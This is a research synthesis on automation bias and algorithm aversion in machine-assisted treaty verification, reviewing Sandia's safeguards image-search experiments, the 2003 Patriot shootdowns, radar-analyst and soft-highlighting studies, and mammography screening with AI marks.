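# Automation bias and human judgment in machine-assisted verification

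## How machine flags and human judgment meet in verification

Verification means checking whether states keep their promises in international agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, a task it calls safeguards. States declare their nuclear facilities and materials to the agency, and its staff compare the declarations with satellite images, camera footage, documents and what they find on site. In 2021 the agency maintained more than 1,300 surveillance cameras that ran around the clock. The IAEA describes artificial intelligence as a way to automate routine processes and support human decisions. Analysts, who interpret images, signals and documents at a desk, and inspectors, who visit sites or help to choose them, can then spend their time on more valuable work.

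People who judge machine output, which is sometimes wrong, can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A single mistake doesn't prove either tendency. If software is right 95 times in 100, an analyst who accepts its every flag (any machine output that marks an item, place or event as worth a person's attention) will accept some wrong ones, but may still do better than by following any other rule.

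### From satellite image to site visit

Before a satellite photographs a nuclear site that a state has declared, someone chooses the site and the date, so places that nobody thought to photograph are left out of the process. A model then labels the image. *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery* describes a system that sorts the contents of an image into classes such as building, road and water. The paper proposes comparing the result with the state's declaration to find changes in infrastructure, as preliminary screening for image analysts.

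Software flags differences that exceed a threshold, which somebody has to set. Some errors remain at any threshold. *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets*, which tests a building detector meant for nuclear monitoring, reports that the detector found most, but not all, structures of interest and produced some false positives.

The analyst who opens a flagged image can accept or reject the flag, but may also look only where the software has drawn an outline and miss a trench at the edge of the frame. The findings go into a report, and when the report is summarised, a "possible new building" can become a "new building". Inspection planners read that summary rather than the image. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the IAEA routinely uses satellite imagery to evaluate what states tell it and to plan inspections, and *Verifying International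 Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a similar use for finding suspect data centres. An inspector then visits the site and finds out whether the building is, for example, a reactor hall or a storage shed.

The site visit is the only step that checks a flag against what is actually on the ground, and only flags that pass every earlier step get a visit. Nobody routinely visits places where the software gave no flag and the analyst saw nothing, so an organisation learns far more about its false alarms (flags where there is nothing of interest) than about its misses (things of interest that the machine did not flag).

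*Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (2025) describes how people in Wisconsin checked the detections of a model that searched satellite images for farms spreading manure in winter. An environmental group tried to follow up every detection it received, while staff at the state's Department of Natural Resources screened the detections before passing them to regional colleagues. Detections with low confidence scores were much less likely to be real events, but after the department's screening, field staff confirmed the remaining low-score detections as often as the high-score ones. The screeners had data the model lacked, including summer images that helped them rule out shrubs, trees, buildings and roadways. These results measure precision, the share of forwarded flags that prove right, which does not account for real events that a screener wrongly discarded.

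### Errors of commission, errors of omission and aversion

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two usual forms of automation bias. These are commission errors, in which a person accepts a wrong flag, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. An analyst makes a commission error by reporting a new building where the software outlined a shadow, and an omission error by closing the file on an unflagged image that shows a real excavation. Experience alone does not reliably prevent these errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that experts as well as novices monitored automation poorly, chiefly when other tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice did not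 fix the problem.

The evidence for algorithm aversion comes from a different kind of task. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play a university admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. Some participants first saw their own estimates, a statistical model's, or both for 15 forecasts, alongside the true results; a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine a bonus on ten further forecasts. The model forecast better than people in all five studies, yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that this happens because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

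The finding is worrying because an analyst who spends the morning dismissing false alarms sees many of the machine's mistakes. But it does not apply directly to analysts, because the participants made one all-or-nothing choice for ten rounds, whereas an analyst can accept one flag and reject the next.

### Sensitivity, threshold and the share of flags that are right

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, separates two influences on error rates. Sensitivity is how well a person or machine can tell items of interest from the rest. The decision threshold is how much evidence it takes to answer "yes". Lowering the threshold produces more hits (correct "yes" answers) but also more false alarms. The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve.

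The invented figures below describe one model screening 10,000 images. Its sensitivity is the same in every row, with d′ equal to 3.

| Setting | Images with something of interest | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, rare targets | 100 | 95 | 5 | 868 | 10% |
| High threshold, rare targets | 100 | 70 | 30 | 66 | 51% |
| Low threshold, common targets | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 438 | 92% |

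The higher threshold in the second row cuts the analyst's pile from 963 flags to 136, but the model misses 30 targets instead of 5. The third row uses the same low threshold as the first, and the only change is that targets are more common. A flag is now almost certainly correct, whereas in the first row it had a one-in-ten chance of being correct. A model can therefore perform very well on a test collection in which half the images contain a target, yet overwhelm an analyst with false alarms when targets are rare.

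Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished between acting on a flag and trusting that no flag means nothing is there. Human-factors writers call these responses "compliance" and "reliance", but in treaty work "compliance" already means a state keeping its obligations, so "accepting flags" and "relying on silence" are clearer here. In principle the two are separate. Willingness to accept flags should depend on the share of flags that are right, and willingness to rely on silence should depend on the share of unflagged items that are empty.

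False alarms can make people distrust a machine's all-clear signals. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, with two seconds per image. Before each image, a red cue indicated "threat" or a green cue indicated "no threat". Changing the accuracy of the green cues made no difference to how readily students accepted red ones. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, students stopped relying on green cues altogether, although 90% of those were right.

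The students also did worse than the cues alone. In the groups with the better aids, a person who ignored the image and followed the cue would have reached a d′ of 3.03; the students reached 2.05 in their first cued block and 2.39 in their second. They gave the machine too little weight, which is algorithm aversion in the sense defined above. The task was very different from satellite analysis, because half of all images held a target and students learned after each one whether they had been right. Still, the findings suggest that we shouldn't assume a person's review always improves the result.

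### Why people overlook rare things

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the classic result, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when targets fell from 50% of trials to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, searchers require more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to detect it (sensitivity) stays about the same. The shift toward answering "nothing there" was 1.8 standard deviations, while the change in sensitivity, 0.13, was indistinguishable from zero.

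Professional searchers (radiologists and airport screeners) showed no reliable difference from novices. The size of the effect is less certain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which publication bias could explain, and most of the experiments included targets in 2 to 5% of trials, while secret nuclear sites are rarer than that. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because they were told so often that nothing was there that they came to expect it. Verification analysts seldom get such prompt feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate their problem.

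In the first row of the table, about one in 1,800 unflagged images contains a target the machine missed. If the prevalence effect carries over, which is an inference from search experiments, an analyst who rechecks these images will overlook many of the missed targets, and a better model will make the remaining errors harder to catch because they are rarer. With flagged images, the analyst may instead trust the machine too little. When nine flags in ten are wrong, correct flags are rare, and the more likely mistake is to dismiss one.

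The remedy depends on why people miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets in the sparse searches that followed. A verification body could imitate this by adding known cases to the queue. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter or more varied shifts might help more.

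### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and, in automatic mode, fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly succeeded each time. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

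The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The official accident summary, quoted in The Register (2004), attributes the loss to its misidentification as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Commanders then put launchers on standby to allow a second look before any shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army engineering psychologist, explains how that precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

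The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software under a largely automatic protocol. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq nine enemy missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition sorties, so even a very low rate of misclassification could lead to a friendly death. Automation bias was not the only cause. The Board also blamed equipment that identified friendly aircraft very poorly and communications so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The officer in the F-18 case misjudged what the system would do with his order, which is not quite the same as accepting a flag.

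Kahn and colleagues sort the causes of automation bias into three levels. The first is the user, whose knowledge and beliefs about a system may not match what it can do. The Tesla driver in a fatal 2016 crash, for example, had been watching a film while the car steered. The second is technical design, which includes the interface and the authority it gives people. Airbus aircraft enforce hard limits on what a pilot can do, while Boeing's let the pilot override them. The third is the organisation, with its training, rules and procedures. At this level, the study compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's similar AEGIS system, whose crews learned to put human judgment first. In 1988 AEGIS correctly identified a climbing civilian airliner, but the crew of the USS *Vincennes* reported a descending military aircraft and shot the airliner down, killing nearly 300 people.

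For a verification body, the framework's three levels correspond to what analysts know about a model's typical failures, whether they see its marks before or after examining the image, and what happens to an analyst who overrules it. The framework has a single case study for each level, so it classifies the causes of automation bias but doesn't establish which matters most.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that placing a person in front of a machine is not a safeguard in itself. Kahn's example is F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Verification bodies therefore need to ask both how people treat flags and who should decide where inspectors go. Experiments on safeguards images at Sandia National Laboratories and a nine-country experiment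 on trust in AI have tested the first question directly. Their results can't settle the second, because Wisconsin's screeners improved on their model, while the students with the blurred digits would have done better to follow the cue.

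## Safeguards image-search experiments at Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Albuquerque, has tested how people respond when software gives them wrong advice about images. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues explain in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* that the group took this up because analysts and inspectors can't review all the data that might bear on a state's nuclear programme without algorithms, and because the IAEA's Department of Safeguards has said it has zero tolerance for misses from some of these tools. No model or analyst meets that standard, so the practical measure is how much the two miss together.

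The researchers drew the output themselves and told participants that a machine learning algorithm had produced it. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, explain that the images on which a real model fails may differ systematically from the rest. If a real detector failed mostly on dim or cluttered images, for example, people would do worse on those images anyway, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the wrong output from the effect of the hard image. With mock output, they could put right and wrong marks on closely matched images and set the exact share of each. The drawback is that mock errors fall on easy and hard images alike, which a real model's errors probably wouldn't.

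### A T among ten letters

Each image shows ten grey letters on a cloudy grey background. The target is a T with a centred crossbar, and the other letters are L-like shapes whose crossbar sits off centre. Any letter may be on its side or upside down. Participants viewed 120 images, 72 of which (60%) contained a T, and clicked "target present" or "target absent" for each. They got no feedback. All were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and were paid two dollars for the task.

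In four of the five experiments, a blue box surrounded the letter that the algorithm had supposedly identified as a T. Participants read beforehand that the output might not always be accurate. A false alarm was a box around an L in an image with no T, and a miss was an image with a T but no box. The researchers also included a combined error, in which the image contained a T but the box surrounded an L. This error is hard to score because a person who sees the box and clicks "target present" without checking the letter is right by accident. The safeguards equivalent would be sending an inspector to the wrong building at a site that is hiding something.

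The 37 participants in Experiment 1, which had no boxes, were right on 80.2% of images and found about 74% of the targets. They spent longer on images where they missed a T than on images where they found one, so they were not rushing when they missed.

Those 37 remained after the researchers removed 21 people who had clicked more or less at random. The researchers excluded anyone who failed three or more of ten attention checks or scored below 60%, the score a person would get by clicking "target present" every time. This rule was less effective in the later experiments, because a careless person could click "present" whenever a box appeared, score well above 60% and stay in the sample. The researchers excluded more than a third of recruits from Experiment 1 but only about one in eight from Experiments 3 to 5. Some of the gap between unaided and aided readers is therefore probably due to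 this difference in screening. Experiment 2 is least affected, because it admitted only "master" workers, a status the site gives for consistently good work, and lost only 8 of 216.

### Better boxes and less searching

Experiment 2 gave each of 208 people one of six mock models, which were right on 50% to 95% of images. False alarms, misses and combined errors were equally common. The first two columns below come from Matzen and colleagues, and the other two follow from the mix of images in each condition.

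| Model accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Accuracy from following the boxes blindly | Share of unboxed images that contain a T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 67% | 42% |
| 60% | 88% | 73% | 33% |
| 70% | 91% | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 93% | 87% | 17% |
| 90% | 96% | 93% | 8% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | 4% |

Readers did better overall and answered faster as the model improved. Matzen and colleagues stress that people scored higher even with a model that was right half the time than with no model, 87% against 80%. But the people who saw the model's boxes were master workers and those who didn't were ordinary workers, so some of the gain may come from the difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2020) supports the claim better. It compared five ways of showing mock model output with a no-output condition. People did as well or better with the output in nearly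 every case, although the mock model was poor. Marks on the image (boxes, heat maps and masks) mostly helped more than a histogram or a line of text beside it. A correct mark cut the time to find a target from 4.3 seconds to under 2.9.

The table also shows how little the readers added when the model was accurate. With the 50% model, they scored 20 points more than a person who simply followed the boxes. With the 95% model, the two scores were practically the same. The ordinary workers in Experiment 4 whose instructions had no special emphasis averaged 92% with a 90% model, slightly below the 93% they would have scored by blindly following the boxes. Like the students with the blurred digits, they would have done no worse without looking at the images.

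Overall accuracy doesn't show how readers did when the model was wrong. They could check a box at a glance, and those with the 70%, 80% and 90% models correctly rejected 94%, 97% and 89% of false alarms. Readers did significantly worse with the 95% model than with the 50% model, so some had stopped checking the boxes. Misses were much harder to catch. Readers with the same three models found 66%, 67% and 52% of the unmarked targets, fewer than the 74% that people found without help. The 52% figure is a rough estimate because each person with the 90% model saw only four such images and individual results varied widely.

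The prevalence effect may contribute to these omission errors. Although 60% of all the images contain a target, only 4% of those without a box do when the model is 95% accurate. Skipping the search is also fairly sensible for someone paid a flat two dollars, which is one reason to be careful about calling the behaviour automation bias. Matzen and colleagues name low motivation as a major limitation of the study, and professional analysts may well search harder.

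At the end, participants estimated how often the output had been right. Among people with the 50% model, those who overestimated it answered correctly on 67.0% of the images where it was wrong, compared with 85.0% for those who judged it accurately and 78.5% for those who underestimated it. All three groups were right on 98.8% of the images where the output was correct, so those who underestimated the model did no worse on those images. The researchers suggest that participants' errors may have led them to overestimate the model, rather than the reverse, because people who notice fewer mistakes will think the model better than it is. Verification analysts, who also seldom get feedback, could form the same false impression.

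### Kinds of error, and what instructions changed

Experiment 3 assigned 587 participants to 18 conditions, which combined three levels of model accuracy (70%, 80% and 90%) with six mixes of errors. As accuracy rose across those levels, people caught 78%, 74% and 64% of the errors when all were false alarms, and 48%, 43% and 37% when all were misses. People clearly caught more of the false alarms, but the decline as accuracy rose was not statistically significant in these conditions.

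Response times suggest that the two failures have different causes. People who wrongly accepted a false alarm answered quickly, which suggests they hadn't checked the box. Most participants caught all or nearly all of the false alarms, but a minority (five people with the 70% model and eleven with the 90% model) caught almost none. People who failed to find an unmarked T took as long as people who found it, which indicates that many of them looked but didn't see it. Training or supervision might get people to check the boxes, but it is harder to see what would help those who make a real effort to find the T and still miss it.

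Carelessness could explain some of this result, but probably not all of it. The participants were ordinary workers, and the exclusion rule did not remove people who just followed the boxes. As a rough check, suppose a quarter of the sample did this and found no unmarked targets. For the average to be 37%, everyone else must have found about half, which is still well below 74%.

Experiments 4 (303 participants) and 5 (300 participants) reused the 70%, 80% and 90% models from Experiment 2 and changed only the last screen of instructions. That screen stressed the participant's own performance in Experiment 4 and warned about the model's errors in Experiment 5. The table shows the share of the model's misses that participants found.

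| Emphasis in the instructions | 70% model | 80% model | 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 4: every image matters | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Experiment 4: images with a T matter most | 28% | 29% | 35% |
| Experiment 4: images without a T matter most | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Experiment 5: watch for any model error | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Experiment 5: watch for false alarms | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| Experiment 5: watch for misses | 30% | 31% | 32% |

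The third row is surprising because that group was not warned about misses. They were told that classifying the images without a T was the most important part of the job, and they apparently took this as a reason to search the images without boxes. They found significantly more of the targets the model had missed than the group told that every image mattered. They also took longer over the ones they got wrong, so they were searching and failing instead of accepting the image as empty. A warning specifically about misses had no measurable effect, but a general warning to look out for model errors helped with both kinds of error, compared with the plain instruction in the first row.

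This suggests that a safeguards department should ask analysts to confirm that an unflagged image is empty instead of giving them a caution. But the best result in the table is 51%, so even the most effective wording left about half of the missed targets unfound.

### Cooling towers, experts and confidence ratings

Recognising nuclear equipment takes training, unlike recognising a T, so the group repeated the exercise with photographs of real structures. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues asked people whether each image contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the narrow-waisted concrete kind seen at power stations. The other images showed windmills, smokestacks and plumes of steam from an unseen source. Some participants worked alone, and others had mock output that was 80% accurate. Most participants were online workers, whom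 the researchers treated as novices. A few were nuclear fuel cycle specialists who worked at Sandia.

Correct output helped both novices and experts. When the model drew a wrong box or omitted one it should have drawn, novices misclassified more images than they did with no aid, while experts did about as well as they did without it. Experts even did better than with no aid when the model correctly drew no boxes, although the screen looks the same as it would without a model, presumably because the absence of boxes gave them some information.

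The novices' trouble with false alarms is the more important part of the result. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that false alarms hurt performance in the letter task only at the highest model accuracy, but hurt performance with cooling towers at 80% accuracy. A person who isn't sure what a cooling tower looks like can't correct a wrong box by looking inside it. The group's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues), adds that novices relied on the model's output more than experts did for the most difficult images.

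Safeguards experts may still be susceptible to automation bias. The test included so few of them that it could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy, and cooling towers are among the most distinctive nuclear structures. Expertise is also narrow. Gastelum and colleagues expect that analysts and inspectors will sometimes encounter unfamiliar equipment and then behave more like the novices. A reactor specialist judging a photograph of an enrichment hall may be such a case. Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022), in *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, found different patterns in the letter and nuclear tasks. They concluded that developers should test output in the setting where people will use it, especially when the target is vague or ill-defined. Much safeguards work fits that description, since undeclared activity has no standard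 appearance.

The same risk appears with text. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions* (2023) found that accurate model suggestions could improve people's decisions about whether passages in documents are classified, while inaccurate ones could impair them.

A natural remedy is to show the model's confidence. In *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, Jones, Trumbo and colleagues compared five conditions in a visual search task: appropriate, random, inflated and deflated confidence values, and no values. Random values probably harmed performance. Non-random values of any kind were probably better than none for maintaining accuracy over time. Oddly, appropriate values helped no more than inflated or deflated ones.

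One explanation is that people use confidence to rank items and ignore the number itself, though the experiment doesn't establish this. If the model shows 90% for a clear case and 60% for a doubtful one, the reader knows which to check more carefully, even if the true figures are 70% and 40%. That would be enough for deciding which image to open next, but a rule such as "request clarification from the state above 80%" would need accurate percentages.

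The group's later work has turned to on-site inspection. *Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2024) examines trust in a spoken assistant for measuring nuclear material. It lists noise, jet lag, language barriers, time pressure and possible safety hazards as difficulties inspectors face. Participants in the earlier experiments searched for Ts at their own computers with no time limit, so attention is unlikely to be better in the field.

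### How many targets a person and a model find together

The experiments allow a rough estimate of when an aid helps. Suppose a reader examines every image in a set with 100 targets, each in its own image. If the model marks 90 of the targets, and the reader accepts all 90 marks and finds half of the other 10, the reader finds 95 targets with the aid, compared with the 74 they would find without it.

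Suppose an evader knows how the detector works and arranges things so that it misses all 100 targets. If the reader searches unmarked images as before and finds half the targets, the total falls to 50, which is 24 fewer than without the aid.

Only the 74 was measured, in Experiment 1. The 90, the one-half and the reader's perfect acceptance of correct marks are assumptions. People in Experiment 2 came close to perfect acceptance, and the one-half was chosen to be near the 52% that readers of the 90% model achieved.

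In general, let *p* be the share of targets that the model marks, *r* the share of unmarked targets that the reader finds and *u* the share that the reader would find unaided. The pair finds *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. The aid breaks even when this equals *u*, which gives

*p* = (*u* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

With *u* = 0.74 and *r* = 0.5, the break-even rate is 0.24/0.5, or 48%. If a model marks fewer than 48 of the 100 targets, the reader does worse with it than alone. A model that marks 90% of ordinary targets still helps until evaders hide about 47% of all targets from it.

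The result depends heavily on how well people search unmarked images, and the experiments gave very different figures for that.

| Unmarked targets the reader finds | Condition it comes from | Break-even share for the model | Found if the model marks 90 | Found if it marks none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | Experiment 2, 80% model | 21% | 97 | 67 |
| 52% | Experiment 2, 90% model | 46% | 95 | 52 |
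| 37% | Experiment 3, 90% model, misses only | 59% | 94 | 37 |
| 20% | Experiment 4, 80% model, every image matters | 68% | 92 | 20 |

When the model works, the reader's diligence raises the total only from 92 to 97. Under complete evasion, detection depends entirely on that diligence. An organisation that judges its analysts by everyday results could therefore let their searching decay without seeing any change in the numbers. The tool's good record is part of what the evader exploits. In the 2020 experiment, where the mock model was poor, people found 75% of the targets it had left unmarked, about the same as without help. They found only about 68% when the model had also marked the wrong letter.

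In Sandia's experiments, the objects the simulated model missed were no harder to see than those it found. A real model may miss objects that are small, shadowed or half-buried, and unaided people would also find fewer than 74% of those. The harm done by the aid is the difference between how many of the same objects people find with and without it, and nobody has measured this for camouflaged objects. If an evader instead uses something that confuses software but not people, such as a pattern painted on a roof, the 74% baseline is fair and the loss measured against it is real.

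The other, larger difference is that participants had to open every image, and analysts can't. An unaided team with time for only a quarter of the images would find about 18 of the 100 targets instead of 74, and even a mediocre detector would do better. But a team that opens only flagged images finds nothing when the evader succeeds, because *r* is then zero. This is an argument for spending some analyst time on unflagged images, however good the detector seems, and for choosing some of those images without the detector's help.

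### Whether to accept more false alarms

The Sandia group advises developers to set detection thresholds so that models miss fewer targets, even though they will raise more false alarms. Gastelum and colleagues argue in the cooling-tower paper that a missed target is the worse mistake in safeguards and that people catch false alarms far more easily than misses. They also expect existing workflows to filter out the extra false alarms, since an analyst who is unsure about a flag will pass it to a peer or a senior colleague, who can dismiss it and explain why.

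Experiment 3 offers some further support. With the 90% model, when two-thirds of the errors were false alarms, people caught 89% of the false alarms and 44% of the misses. When only one-third were false alarms, they caught 50% of the false alarms and 26% of the misses. Frequent, easily spotted mistakes seem to have kept people alert, although the improvement on misses was not statistically significant and nothing similar appeared with the 70% and 80% models.

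Experiment 3 swapped one miss for one false alarm and held the total number of errors fixed. When targets are rare, however, lowering a real threshold adds many more false alarms than it removes misses. In the invented example of the previous section, with 100 targets among 10,000 images, the lower threshold marks 95 targets instead of 70 and produces 868 false alarms instead of 66. That is about 32 extra false alarms for each extra target. If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm, finding the 25 additional targets adds about 67 hours of work.

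That may be an acceptable trade-off, but the benefit disappears if analysts start to dismiss too many correct flags along with the wrong ones. At the high threshold, a reader who accepts all 70 correct flags and finds half of the 30 unmarked targets ends up with 85. At the low threshold, the reader finds an average of 2.5 of the 5 unmarked targets and must accept at least 82.5 of the 95 correct flags to do as well. A reader who wrongly dismisses more than about 13% of the correct flags therefore finds fewer targets than at the high threshold. If nobody opens unflagged images, this limit rises to about 26%, because lowering the threshold then adds more targets.

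The letter task can't show whether analysts would dismiss that many flags. In its worst condition, the 50% model of Experiment 2, 44% of the boxes surrounded a real T, and readers still accepted practically all the correct ones. At the low threshold in the example, only 10% of flags are right. Satellite images also take longer to check than letters, and Matzen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with a second task did worse with an aid prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses, because every alert took time to check. However, the distrust of the all-clear that students showed after too many false alarms could be useful in safeguards, if it sent analysts back to search the unflagged images and if they had the hours to do it.

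The cooling-tower novices accepted false alarms that they couldn't evaluate. Gastelum and colleagues still prefer false alarms for such users because a real analyst would ask for help. This reasoning is plausible, but it depends heavily on a colleague dismissing the surplus flags. Every participant worked alone, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether a second reader corrects the first or is swayed by knowing that the first accepted the flag.

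The advice looks sound for tools that search for fairly common, easily recognised objects, such as known types of container in camera footage. For rare and ambiguous targets, the right threshold depends on how many correct flags analysts dismiss when most flags are wrong. A safeguards department could measure this by adding images of known facilities to the queue at its intended threshold and counting how many its analysts reject.

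## Aerial image interpreters and radiologists who see machine marks

Sandia tested too few nuclear specialists to show whether professional skill protects people from machine errors. Studies of military image analysts and radiologists provide better evidence. Both groups search complicated images for a living, and researchers have given both software that marks suspicious spots, sometimes wrongly.

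### Radar analysts who knew how often the marks were right

Automatic target recognition software picks out likely military targets in images. Setter, Marciano and colleagues at the University of Haifa tested a simulated version on 12 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (2007). The analysts read synthetic aperture radar images, which come from airborne radar and look little like photographs. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, and red rectangles surrounded the objects that the software had supposedly recognised.

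The researchers varied the share of rectangles that held a real target (80%, 50% or 33%) and told the analysts which share to expect. Every analyst read 12 images at each percentage, plus mirror images of the same 12 without rectangles, so each aided score can be compared with a matching unaided score.

| Share of marks that are right | Targets reported without marks | Targets reported with marks | Non-targets reported without marks | Non-targets reported with marks |
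|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

With the best marks, analysts reported more objects of both kinds, and with the worst marks they reported fewer of both. Setter and colleagues conclude that the marks mainly moved the analysts' decision threshold, because sensitivity (d′) with and without marks differed little at any level. The remaining differences range from 0.06 to 0.25, and the paper's table is inconsistent about their direction.

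The experts adjusted in a sensible direction, but the bottom row shows that they found only 52% of the targets. They could have found 66%, with a few more false alarms, by ignoring the rectangles. For a safeguards department that considers a miss the worse mistake, avoiding those false alarms doesn't make up for the missed targets. The study pools marked and unmarked objects, so it can't show whether the experts rejected correct marks or searched the rest of the image less thoroughly.

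Setter and colleagues advise developers to give analysts a valid estimate of the system's reliability. This is difficult in verification because the share of correct flags falls as targets become rarer, so the estimate has to come from the analyst's own queue. An analyst who was given a figure from a test collection full of targets and then worked through images with very few would lower their threshold when they should raise it.

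### Soft highlighting on satellite images

A rectangle also looks the same whether the software's confidence is high or low. Setter and colleagues expected analysts to do better if they knew the confidence for each object, because they could then relax their threshold only where the software was probably right. Kneusel and Mozer built such a display, described in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016). Soft highlighting replaces boxes with a tint that grows stronger as the software's confidence rises.

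The researchers trained a neural network to recognise McDonald's restaurants in greyscale satellite images of US towns. The network examines every patch of 100 by 100 pixels in a larger image and estimates the probability that the patch contains part of a restaurant. The software assigns that probability to the patch's central pixel, then smooths the map so that neighbouring pixels have similar values. It tints the image red by setting each pixel's saturation to its value on the map, from 0 to 1, and leaving its brightness unchanged. Confident detections appear vivid red and doubtful ones faint pink, with the roofs and roads still visible.

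For comparison, the researchers drew red boxes around the places where the map's value was at least 0.5. This produced six boxes per image on average. No image held more than one restaurant, so at least five boxes in six were wrong.

The participants were online workers. In the first satellite experiment, every image contained a restaurant, and 84 people clicked until they found it. Soft highlighting cut the typical search time from 9.7 seconds to 5.4 in the comparison with no highlighting, and from 7.4 to 5.2 in the comparison with boxes. In the other two experiments, each with 90 people, a third of the images had no restaurant, and participants could say so. One of these experiments sounded a buzzer after each wrong click and let people continue, while the other allowed only one answer per image.

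| Measure | No highlighting | Boxes | Soft highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, buzzer version | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Seconds spent on empty images, buzzer version | 9.4 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Restaurants found, single answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Sensitivity (d′), single answer | 2.07 | 2.45 | 2.60 |

The single-answer version is closer to an analyst's work, and in that version the gain over boxes was small, with a difference in d′ just short of statistical significance. Both kinds of highlighting led people to report more restaurants in images that contained none. Still, people with either kind outperformed the network on its own, whereas Sandia's participants added almost nothing to an accurate model's performance.

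The network scored roughly one restaurant in four below 0.5. These restaurants got no box but could still get a faint tint, and the most useful result is that people in the buzzer version found more of them with soft highlighting than with boxes or no highlighting. Soft highlighting could therefore reduce omission errors where the software gives a target a low score that still produces a tint. It would do little against an evader who has learned to push the score close to zero, because then there is no tint. Kneusel and Mozer tested only novices and leave open how much experts would gain.

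People overlooked unboxed restaurants no more often with the boxes than with no highlighting. This was surprising because most earlier studies, many of them with radiologists, had found that highlighting made people miss more of the unmarked targets. Perhaps so many of the boxes were wrong that nobody relied on them.

### Screening radiologists and the cancers that software missed

Kneusel and Mozer summarise several of those earlier studies. In 2001, Zheng and colleagues found that radiologists did better with marks from a detector that caught 90% of targets and raised one false alarm for every two images. With weaker detectors, they did worse than without marks, mainly because they missed more unmarked targets. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues found that a mark in the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as no mark.

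Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured the same effect with current software. Ten readers from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with commercial software that marked any region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers chose cases on which the software was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 cancer-free mammograms.

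On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without the software to 39% (five or six) with it. Their eyes also paused slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort.

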